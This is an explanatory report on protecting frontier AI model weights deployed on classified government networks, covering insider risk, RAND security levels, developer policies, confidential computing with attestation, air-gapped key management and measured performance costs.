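Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the model can memorise parts of the data it trains on. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce training passages word for word. A model fine-tuned on secret reports may therefore contain parts of them where nobody can locate them. Even if testers question the model for weeks without extracting a secret, they haven't proved that it contains none. A cautious security officer will treat the whole file as classified at the same level as its training data and refuse to release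 it.

The developer then has a version of its own model that it can't bring back to its own systems. Its uncleared staff can't test it for dangerous behaviour, and the original model's hash no longer matches, so the host needs a new reference value from whoever did the training. The work also has to start again whenever a new base model arrives, which could be several times a year under the 30-day target.

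Some hosts may avoid part of this with an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the software applies on top of the original weights. Only the adapter is trained on classified data, so the base model stays identical to the developer's copy and the hash check still works. But a small file is easier to steal. At 10 megabits per second, a one-gigabyte adapter takes 13 minutes to transfer, compared with nine days for the full terabyte of weights. The thief would need the matching base weights to run the adapter, but that is little protection if the base is an open-weight model.

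The ban on returning weights makes it easier for a host to stop theft. It removes one of the few legitimate reasons to send a weights file out, so the host can block every outbound weights file without having to judge exceptions.

### Retiring old weights and old drives

Every replaced model has to be removed from storage, backups, test machines and the computer that scanned it on arrival. Deleting a file usually removes only its index entry, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives also keep spare areas that ordinary software can't reach. If the host encrypted the file from the start, it can destroy the key instead, as long as nobody has kept a copy. Drives that have held classified data are usually physically destroyed, and NSA guidance calls for grinding solid-state drives into particles no larger than 2 millimetres.

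Some drives fail long before the machine is retired. A hypothetical installation with 2,000 drives and a 1% annual failure rate would replace 20 a year. Companies normally return failed drives under warranty, but a classified host keeps them. Large storage systems spread each file over many drives, so a single drive holds only fragments of the weights. An administrator could instead copy all the weights onto a healthy drive, report it as failed and steal it before it is shredded. To prevent this, a second person needs to check the drive's serial number when it leaves the rack and again when it is destroyed.

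Whole supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory also retire sooner now, after three to five years instead of five or six, according to Vox. The next weapons machine there, Mission, is meant to run "frontier-scale AI models", according to the laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026). Weights will therefore need to be installed on it while older machines still hold theirs.

A developer can ask for a signed certificate listing every drive the host has destroyed, though it will cover only copies the host knows about.

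## Are weights safer on classified networks than in the developer's own clusters?

Weights are probably safer from remote hackers on a classified network than in a developer's own cluster, but less safe from administrators. Nobody has published a test comparing the two, so this judgement rests on security standards, company policies and leaks of other kinds of files. Whichever is safer, the developer keeps its own copy of the weights, so a classified deployment gives a thief one more place to try.

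### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of weight security is a scale from SL1 to SL5 that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that the protection can probably withstand, and each has a list of minimum measures. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it asks about insiders |
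|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of all sensitive actions, but no aim of stopping insiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that resist copying; at most 20 people able to make copies; screening every six months |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | No third-party access; reliability checks like those for nuclear weapons staff |
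| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

The experts disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

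On this scale, a classified site may already have the isolated network and guarded rooms of SL5 and still fail SL3. Under SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and SL4 extends the ban to the whole protected installation. The host's administrators are third parties from the developer's point of view, so the site fails SL3 if they can read the weights.

That reading is strict, and a host could reply that it is the responsible organisation and its administrators are its own staff. Even then, the administrators would have to work through copy-resistant interfaces, and no more than 20 of them could have the ability to copy the file. An ordinary server meets neither condition. RAND considered models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, and its solution at SL5 was to keep the weights inside specialised tamper-resistant hardware. It knew of no existing product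 that did this.

### What later work on SL5 has added

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it. The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from AI companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

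*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft that assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It places the weights in enclaves inside an air-gapped network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that reviewers have tested and signed. Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, two of them must be present at all times, and one must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Visiting supplier technicians need a continuous escort.

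The draft adapts the construction rules for rooms that hold US intelligence, and the group plans to build the full standard on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6. Its members evidently consider classified practices a better starting point than those of an ordinary commercial data center, but still incomplete, since they have more to add.

The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether companies can reach SL5 without government involvement in screening. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, said AI companies can't simply adopt the government's vetting system because clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and the strict separation of information common in secret programmes would slow research too much.

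Those obstacles apply mainly to companies that develop models. A host that only runs a finished model doesn't need hundreds of researchers experimenting on it, and its staff may already hold clearances. If required to, it could adopt some of the draft's staffing rules more easily than the developer.

Other experts place more emphasis on hardware. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible areas of work. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Both would reduce the number of people a developer has to trust, rather than improve how those people are vetted.

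### How secure are the developers' clusters?

Public estimates of developers' security levels are informal. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some at a much lower level. She said researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3.

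By 2026 the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the leading companies as broadly at SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth fell short of SL4, which requires hardware to enforce them. These estimates suggest improvement, but none is an audit, and they may rest on different interpretations of the levels.

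If the 2026 estimate is right, a developer's cluster has some protection against a disgruntled employee but not enough against a capable state. A classified network could easily be safer than that against outside attack, but the comparison is much closer for insiders.

### The case for classified networks

The strongest argument that weights are safer on classified networks is the air gap. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A developer that sells access to its model has to connect its servers to customers, but a classified host can keep its servers off the internet. A hacker abroad then needs a person, an infected device or a compromised supplier to get inside.

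Classified facilities also have better physical protection. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct data, and rooms used for US intelligence may need shielding against this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that data center standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified environments. The shielding matters only against sophisticated attackers, but frontier developers are least prepared for attackers of that kind.

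A classified host also has cleared staff and a legal duty to monitor its users, and people who leak secrets can go to prison. Private employers can run background checks and sue, but they can't search intelligence files or prosecute anyone.

The last advantage is that a host uses the model in fewer ways. Developers keep training their models, studying their internals and testing new code on them, and some of that work requires flexible access to the weights. An agency that only wants answers from the model can forbid all such work. Most hosts would lose little by doing so, although those that fine-tune models would have to make an exception.

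### The case against them

The 2016 theft of CIA hacking tools resembles weight theft more closely than Snowden's or Teixeira's leaks do, because the tools, like weights, are files that anyone who has them can use. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had held administrator rights on the isolated network where the agency wrote the tools, copied a large collection of them. WikiLeaks began publishing material from the collection in 2017. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

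The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reported in October 2017 that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no user activity monitoring and no effective controls on removable media. The task force put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is more than 20 times the size of a 1.5-terabyte weights file. The task force also said the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the data to a foreign state without publishing it.

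The case is ten years old, and the government has since tightened its monitoring rules. But the case still shows that an air-gapped network at an intelligence agency can lack basic controls on its own administrators. An outside developer could not have found this out beforehand.

The number of administrators is another weakness of classified networks. The NSA struggled to reduce its privileged users even after Snowden's leak, and a large classified network may have far more administrators than the 20 people whom SL3 allows to copy weights. The relevant figure is how many administrators can reach the servers that hold the model, which hosts don't publish.

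The controls on classified networks also suit documents better than weights, so a host can guard its reports well and still let an administrator make a spare copy of a model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate route of attack because an attacker can steal the model from one forgotten copy even if all the others are well protected.

Isolation also slows maintenance. SL3 calls for critical security updates on production systems within seven days. Every update must first cross the air gap, so administrators may run software with known flaws for longer than the developer would. These administrators are also the people best placed to exploit those flaws.

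The host also has less to lose from a leak. The developer may lose the advantage that its whole business depends on, while an agency hosting the model doesn't own the weights and can go on using them as before. The agency's officials have built their careers on protecting government secrets and will probably put those first when money or staff run short. An agency that considers the model vital to its own work may be more careful.

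### Which insiders do the developers' policies cover?

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer had to protect against insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state, according to the company's public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic first put the standard into effect later that month.

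Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Many host administrators would meet that definition if they count as insiders, but outside readers have disagreed about whether "insider" covers the staff of a company that only runs the data center.

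Despite the exclusion, Anthropic had described plans in 2024 to limit the risk from such people. It planned to end permanent high-level access to weights, require a stated reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access, and place fake weights on its systems as bait. These plans did not amount to a promise that the protection would withstand a determined administrator.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the company also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects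 from future models.

Anthropic recommends that the industry do much more at that threshold, so that even a malicious employee with the highest access, up to the chief executive, would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The company says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. Its planned logging covers its own internal development, so an administrator at a classified host would appear in those logs only if the host agreed to share its records.

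*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of danger, but finds the details vague or missing. The requirement, as quoted in the commentary, doesn't specify whether the protection must withstand insiders, or which organization's insiders it covers.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. Its September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Since SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, a Google model could reach the biological or cyber threshold without the framework recommending protection against insiders. Google's actual security may well be stronger than its published minimum.

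### Two incidents in October 2026

Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone accessed model weights (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the case shows that an employee may betray a developer without touching the weights, for example by recording plans or research ideas, which are easier to steal.

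The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details. It said that no weights, source code or conversations were exposed, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

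The statements about weights come from the two companies, which have an interest in making them. Still, they are consistent with developers guarding their weights more closely than their offices and business software. Anthropic's case shows the risk from suppliers, because the agents got in through another company's product.

Counting public incidents would unfairly favour classified networks, because an incident there might stay secret for years. In contrast, a startup can announce that it has broken into Anthropic, and a criminal charge against an OpenAI employee makes the news. Neither incident therefore shows that developers are less secure than classified hosts.

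### Each site adds a copy

The developer can't keep its weights only on classified networks, because it needs them in its own clusters to serve other customers and to build the next model. A classified deployment therefore adds a new risk to the existing one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten classified sites hold the same model and each has a 1% chance per year of having a copy stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A single theft is enough to lose the weights, because every site holds the same file.

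| Invented case | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| One site at 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent sites at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Ten sites at 1% each, with half of the risk from one shared cause | 5.4% |
| Ten independent sites at 1% each, of which three hold a current model | 3.0% for the current model |
| The developer's cluster at 1%, plus ten sites at 0.1% each | 2.0% |

In the last row, each classified site is ten times safer than the developer's cluster, but adding ten of them still doubles the total risk. The developer can therefore be right to worry about sending its weights to a host, even if the host has better security.

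If each site's own risk stays at 1%, sharing staff or software between sites lowers the chance of at least one theft (third row), because the same flaw or corrupt administrator can cause several thefts at once. In practice, sharing may raise each site's risk, because somebody with access to ten sites can pick the one with the weakest supervision. Sharing also makes tampering worse, since one person could alter the model at every site on the same night.

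Keeping older models at some sites reduces the risk that the newest one is stolen. If seven of ten sites hold only outdated models, a thief who wants the current one has three places to try. Updating every site within 30 days of a release, as the Pentagon wants, removes this protection. A developer could reasonably send its newest model to the two or three sites that need it and update the others later.

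### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to set a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems and lists threats such as tampering, data leakage and model extraction. Section 1513 requires the department to create a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys.

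Section 1513 is more relevant to the problem of host administrators. The framework must address workforce risks, including insider threats, and the theft of AI systems. It covers the numerical parameters, or weights, of trained models. The act requires the department to scale protection to the risk, with the most attention given to the most capable systems.

The act leaves the specific measures to the department. It doesn't cap the number of people who can copy weights or require two-person control. Section 1513 is mainly about procurement, so it would bind a contractor that runs the servers more clearly than a service member or civil servant who does the same job. The next annual authorization act, for fiscal 2027, may change these requirements.

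### The answer for each kind of attacker

A remote hacker will find the copy on the classified network harder to reach, but can still attack the developer's connected cluster instead. The extra copy probably adds only slightly to the risk of remote theft, provided that the air gap is real and the host checks what it brings onto the network.

Sending weights to a government site gives its administrators a chance to steal them that they didn't have before. Clearances and monitoring make an administrator less likely to try or to get away with it, but an administrator of an unprotected server could still steal the weights. The developer's own cluster has its clearest advantage over a classified network against these insiders, though a developer that rents its data centers also has to worry about some outside staff.

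Hosting a copy of the weights on a classified network does little to change the risk from the developer's own insiders, because they can still reach the original in the developer's clusters. The air gap keeps most of the company's staff away from the classified copy, and only those who deliver or support it gain a second opportunity to steal the weights. Classified hosting would protect against these insiders only if the developer gave up its own copy.

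A foreign intelligence service that uses recruited insiders can target either the developer's clusters or the classified network. RAND's experts estimated that the most capable states would have a better than 80% chance of success with bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate at an average technology company with only basic security. They counted a real step towards the weights as success, even if it fell short of full theft. Government vetting should make a classified site harder to penetrate than such a company.

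But foreign intelligence services have been recruiting inside governments for much longer than AI companies have existed, and they already want recruits at sites that hold military and intelligence secrets. If a service has an administrator at such a site when frontier weights arrive, it can ask that person for the weights and doesn't need to recruit anyone new.

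## Can confidential computing keep weights hidden from the host's administrators?

Confidential computing can hide weights from administrators who work through software, as long as the chips and the program that runs the model have no serious flaws. The processor and the GPUs set aside memory that the host's operating system can't read. The developer releases the decryption key only after remotely checking which software is running. Google already uses this method to offer Gemini models for customers' own servers. The method is hardest to apply on an air-gapped network, where the developer can't check anything remotely.

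VAST Data (2026), which sells a confidential computing product, says that model providers are often unwilling to put proprietary weights where another organisation's administrators could inspect them, and that many customers can't send their most sensitive data out to the model. VAST Data has an interest in describing the problem this way, but its description matches how an unprotected server works.

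### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing protects data on both the processor and the GPU. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators can't read. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA added a matching mode to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU mode can't work alone because a confidential virtual machine has to hold the data before the GPU receives it.

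Starting a protected model takes five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery and keeps the key. The host's administrators store and back up the file as usual, but they see only its name, its size and meaningless bytes.
2. An administrator starts a confidential virtual machine from a disk image that the developer supplied. The processor creates a new key for that machine and uses it to encrypt the machine's memory. The administrator can see how much memory and processor time the machine uses, but a dump of its memory contains only encrypted data.
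3. The processor and each GPU sign an attestation, a statement of what they are and what software they have loaded. The administrator can delay or block these messages but can't forge the signatures.
4. The developer's key service compares the attestations with a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that virtual machine can open. The administrator sees an encrypted exchange with the developer's server.
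5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over encrypted links. The administrator sees encrypted traffic and can tell that the GPUs are busy.

The third step depends on secrets that the manufacturers put into the chips. On Intel machines, a small signing program signs the virtual machine's report with a key that Intel has certified, according to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). The checking software sends the GPU a random number to include in its signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report. The GPU's signing key comes from a secret fused into the chip at the factory, combined with measurements of the firmware it loaded at startup.

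An NVIDIA attestation report contains 64 records, most importantly hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues traced how the checking software compares these hashes with reference values from an NVIDIA online service. The software also checks with a second NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates involved has been revoked. If an administrator loads altered firmware onto the GPU, the hashes no longer match and the developer does not release the key.

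The fourth step differs from how most data centers hand out passwords and keys. In an ordinary cluster, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains, a program presents an account identity and receives whatever secrets that identity allows. An administrator who controls the accounts could therefore get the key. With attestation, the key's release depends on what software is running, so controlling the accounts doesn't help.

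In the last step, the software encrypts each piece of data again and places it in a shared area, because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The GPU then collects the data and decrypts it. Gu and colleagues list 44 separate keys that an H100, a Hopper GPU, uses for this and other traffic with the processor. The newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU has to calculate with them, and a hardware firewall blocks the host's access to that memory.

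These steps also make tampering harder. The encryption normally used here includes an integrity check, so a changed weights file fails to decrypt. A changed program produces a different measurement, so the key service does not release the key to it.

### An administrator inside the protected machine

Memory encryption keeps out people outside the virtual machine, but not someone who can log in to it. Schambach and colleagues point out that many data centers manage virtual machines with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a cluster. A Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware treats commands typed there as legitimate.

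In ENCLAVEX, the system that Schambach and colleagues built, a component inside the virtual machine also measures the program that runs the model, and the key service releases the key to that program alone. The system disables the functions that would let someone inside the virtual machine copy the program's memory.

A developer can reduce the problem more simply by supplying an image with no way to log in. An administrator who added a login would change the measurement and lose access to the key. The host then has to leave all maintenance inside the virtual machine to the developer, which many IT departments will dislike.

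### Gemini on a customer's own server

The best-documented commercial case is the connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Before ordering the software, the customer must buy a Dell server in an exact configuration, with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The customer then gives Google the server's service tag and other identifying details, and a Google technician visits to install and configure the software.

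The models run inside confidential virtual machines. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, these machines offer local connection points for chatting with a model and listing the available models. The customer's administrators still control the power, the network and the building, and the server has the usual separate hardware-management controller. Six of the server's drives store data for the confidential virtual machines. If the protection works as described, an administrator who removed all six would still have no readable weights.

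The server needs a constant internet connection, over which Google keeps checking the attestation. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. A drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second could store 1.8 terabytes in 30 minutes, so the deadline alone would not prevent a theft, and the encryption has to. The connection is more useful for letting Google withdraw access from a customer it no longer trusts.

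This makes the model somewhat less reliable for the customer, since an internet outage that lasts all afternoon also stops the model all afternoon. A bank can reduce that risk by buying a second connection, but a warship can't count on having one.

The connected version's documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fast, relatively small and dates from 2025. In April, Sambi (2026) announced in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the latest Flash models were available in preview on Blackwell servers. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* names Gemini 3 Flash for a newer server. The protection has therefore mostly been documented for models less attractive to a thief than Google's strongest. Google may be cautious about sending out its best weights, or it may prefer models that fit on one server.

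All these descriptions come from companies selling the product. Dell claims that models and data stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". No independent test of the complete product appears to be public. Other sellers make similar claims. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using its technology for models on customers' premises, and mentions that Deepgram, a voice AI company, does the same with its weights.

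### The air-gapped version, and a model that vanishes

According to Sambi, Google's air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, while the connected version runs on the customer's own. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, when the connected version was still in preview. Because Google supplies the air-gapped hardware, it controls the server until delivery. Afterwards, it can't run the continuous check that the connected version depends on.

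The cloud company Cirrascale announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on a Google-certified Dell server with eight GPUs, in its own data centers or the customer's. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in memory that loses its contents without electricity, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". He also said that tampering makes the server switch itself off and record a marker, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

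The seller made these claims in an interview that coincided with the product's launch. If they are true, the weights are well protected from someone who unplugs the server and carries it away. The claimed features matter less against an administrator, who would want to take the weights while the server is running. To stop an administrator, Cirrascale's product relies on the same memory encryption and GPU firewall as Google's.

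The interview also does not explain how Cirrascale reloads the model after a power cut. A server with no stored copy of the model and no connection to Google would have nothing to reload. An encrypted copy on a local disk would solve this, but the key would then have to come from somewhere in the building.

Driggers said the server has to connect briefly to Google to get new versions of the model, over a private line if the customer prefers. Customers who can never allow a connection get a replacement server, and Cirrascale takes back the old one after erasing it. That may suit a bank, but a classified site usually can't return equipment that has processed secrets, even if the seller guarantees that the data is gone. It would have to buy and eventually destroy a server for each new version, or six eight-GPU servers a year if a new model came out every two months.

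### Keys and checks behind an air gap

A site with no link to the developer still needs a way to get the key, check attestations and enforce the developer's decision to end access.

| | Connected site | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The developer | A key store in the host's building |
| Who checks attestation | The developer, with current data from the chip makers | A local checker, with data from the last delivery |
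| How access ends | The developer stops approving the server | The permission expires, or somebody removes the key on site |

Fortanix sells a confidential computing system for air-gapped classified networks. The company says that standard confidential computing depends on outside attestation services and fails behind an air gap unless it is designed to work offline. In Fortanix's system, a tamper-resistant device generates, stores and releases keys inside the classified network, and the keys never leave. This is a sensible way to protect the host's own secrets, but protecting a developer's weights also depends on who controls the device, which the design leaves open.

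If the host's administrators manage the local key store and can edit its list of approved software, one of them could build a virtual machine containing a file-copying program, add its measurement to the list and start it. Every attestation would be genuine, and the key store would correctly release the key to that machine. Moving the key store into the building can therefore remove all the protection without anyone breaking the encryption.

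The developer can prevent this by keeping control of the list. The key store would run in its own protected hardware and accept only lists that the developer has signed. Administrators could switch it off or disconnect it, but they couldn't approve new software. The developer would have to carry in a newly signed list with every update. The key store would also have to reject old lists, because one might approve a software version with a known flaw.

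Checking attestations offline is the easier part. The checker can verify a signature without the internet if it already has the manufacturer's certificates, and the host can bring in NVIDIA's reference values and the lists of revoked certificates on a disc. But this information goes out of date. If researchers publish a serious flaw in GPU firmware, a connected key service can refuse affected machines the same day, while an air-gapped one will keep accepting them until the next disc arrives.

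Ending access is harder because the developer can't send the server a message telling it to stop. The developer could issue permissions that expire, for example after 30 days, and renew them with each delivery. The host could then keep using the model for up to 30 days after the developer decided to end access, compared with about 30 minutes for Google's connected version. An administrator may also be able to extend access by setting the server's clock back, so the key store would need its own protected clock or a counter that only moves forward.

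The Pentagon's target of installing new models within 30 days of release would help, because frequent deliveries could carry new permissions, certificates and lists. But a military command may reasonably refuse a model that could stop working in a crisis because a courier was late. A longer permission solves that problem but makes revocation slower. Either way, revocation stops only the protected copy, not one that somebody has already decrypted and taken.

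### What it costs in speed

Some hosts would reject the protection if it made their GPUs much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown in June 2026 on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each test with protection on and off, using the same GPUs and disks, so that the protection was the only difference. They used seven production models across the study. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the slowdown being small.

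| Model and setup | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, software as shipped | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, corrected software | Typically 1.2%, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, corrected software | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, corrected software | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Training in-house models on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

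Most of the large loss in the first row came from the GPU sitting idle between tokens. A GPU normally starts on the next token while the server is still reading the last one, but with protection on, the standard software waited for the encrypted read to finish first. Asad and Grunseid moved the read to a separate worker process, which on one GPU reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

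The other big slowdown came from the instructions the processor sends to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds. In a synthetic test, bundling the instructions into one package removed nearly all of this delay. The protected version went from taking 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one to taking 4% longer.

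With several GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them. Using fewer GPUs reduces that traffic, which is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost less speed on four than on eight. Requests with short answers slow down the most because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the question, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

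Schambach and colleagues found a much larger throughput gap, between 35% and 63%, on a single H200 GPU running a small Llama model. Their hardware was older, but their figures resemble those Asad and Grunseid got from uncorrected software, so the setup may explain much of the difference. A host that simply turns on confidential computing should expect a gap closer to these larger figures, at least until software makers include the corrections by default.

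Loading a model also takes longer, because transfers from the processor to a GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. If eight GPUs load in parallel at those speeds, a one-terabyte model takes about 36 seconds to load instead of 2.4, a delay that hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks.

The benchmark covers only one server, but the very largest models need at least two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder. They also assumed that the protection was secure.

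### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's protection

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined that security against an attacker with all the powers of a host administrator, including the ability to control the hypervisor, replace the GPU's firmware and gain access through the server's management controller. They excluded switching the machine off and the most sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its wiring.

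The study covered one H100 GPU with an AMD processor. NVIDIA has published some of its source code, including the driver in the operating system's core and the attestation tools, so the researchers could modify these and watch what passed between processor and GPU. The GPU's firmware is closed source, as is much of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to run calculations on the GPU. For those parts, the researchers had to rely on indirect observation and NVIDIA's patents.

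Researchers tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window that a host normally uses to control the GPU, four bytes at a time. With protection off, about 8% of the reads returned a value. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 of roughly 4.2 million still returned a value. NVIDIA does not document what those locations do, and the researchers asked it to explain.

They also examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. The control channel encrypted the contents of commands but not labels and position markers. A host could therefore track which commands the virtual machine was sending, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. On another route, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. The leaks they list involve control information and would not by themselves give an administrator the weights.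 The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The study marked the CUDA route as unknown for both secrecy and integrity because CUDA's software is closed-source. An unknown is better than a known vulnerability, but programs that run language models depend on CUDA, so a developer has to rely on NVIDIA's assurances about an important part of the system. The study also contains little about Blackwell or servers with several protected GPUs, which its test machine did not support.

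The processor's half of the protection has a longer public record, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions. The manufacturers fix such flaws with firmware updates, which the host's administrators have to install. A key service can enforce an update by withholding keys from machines that attest to older firmware. At an air-gapped site, this works only after someone has delivered both the update and the key service's new rule.

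### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

Since weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory, an attacker who gets past the firewall can read them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes making a stolen copy hard to use. Standard software stores a model's weights in long, continuous stretches, roughly in the order the model uses them, so an attacker can reconstruct the model from the raw memory contents. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across the memory. The program that runs the model keeps a map of their locations, and the GPU runs at close to its normal speed.

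CloakLM needs no special hardware, but Jain and colleagues say it doesn't protect against someone who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor, because that person can read the map. It therefore does little against host administrators on an ordinary server. It is more useful with a confidential virtual machine, which can hide the map from them. CloakLM would then make it harder to attack the GPU by reading its memory from outside, including in some attacks that need physical access to the hardware.

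### What an administrator can still do

Attestation confirms that the approved software has loaded, but not that it is free of bugs, and programs that run language models are large and change often. An administrator who finds a bug could send a specially written request that makes the program run other code inside the virtual machine, where the weights are readable. That code could then send the weights out disguised as ordinary answers. Administrators are well placed to try this because they can send any number of requests and record all the traffic. The developer can make it harder by keeping the protected software small and limiting how much data can leave the virtual machine.

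The model's normal answers are also exposed to anyone allowed to use it. An administrator could collect them to train an imitation, a method called distillation. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a protected server produced 5,717 tokens per second, or about 494 million a day. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, and the thief would still have to pay to train it. But confidential computing doesn't prevent distillation, and on an air-gapped network the developer doesn't see the usage.

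The host can always switch the model off, and Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's designs are not meant to prevent that. A tamper marker like the one Driggers describes would even let a disgruntled administrator put a server out of service until the supplier had dealt with it. For an agency that depends on the model, losing access to it may be worse than a theft.

The protection also hinders the host's security staff. The Pentagon's July 2026 memorandum requires certified defenders to monitor individual machines, but monitoring software outside a confidential virtual machine can't inspect what runs inside it. Installing the software inside would solve that problem but could give the defenders access to the weights. A security officer may also hesitate to approve a sealed program from an outside company on a classified network. One compromise is to let the host's experts inspect the program before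 the developer finalizes its measurement, and then monitor only the traffic going in and out.

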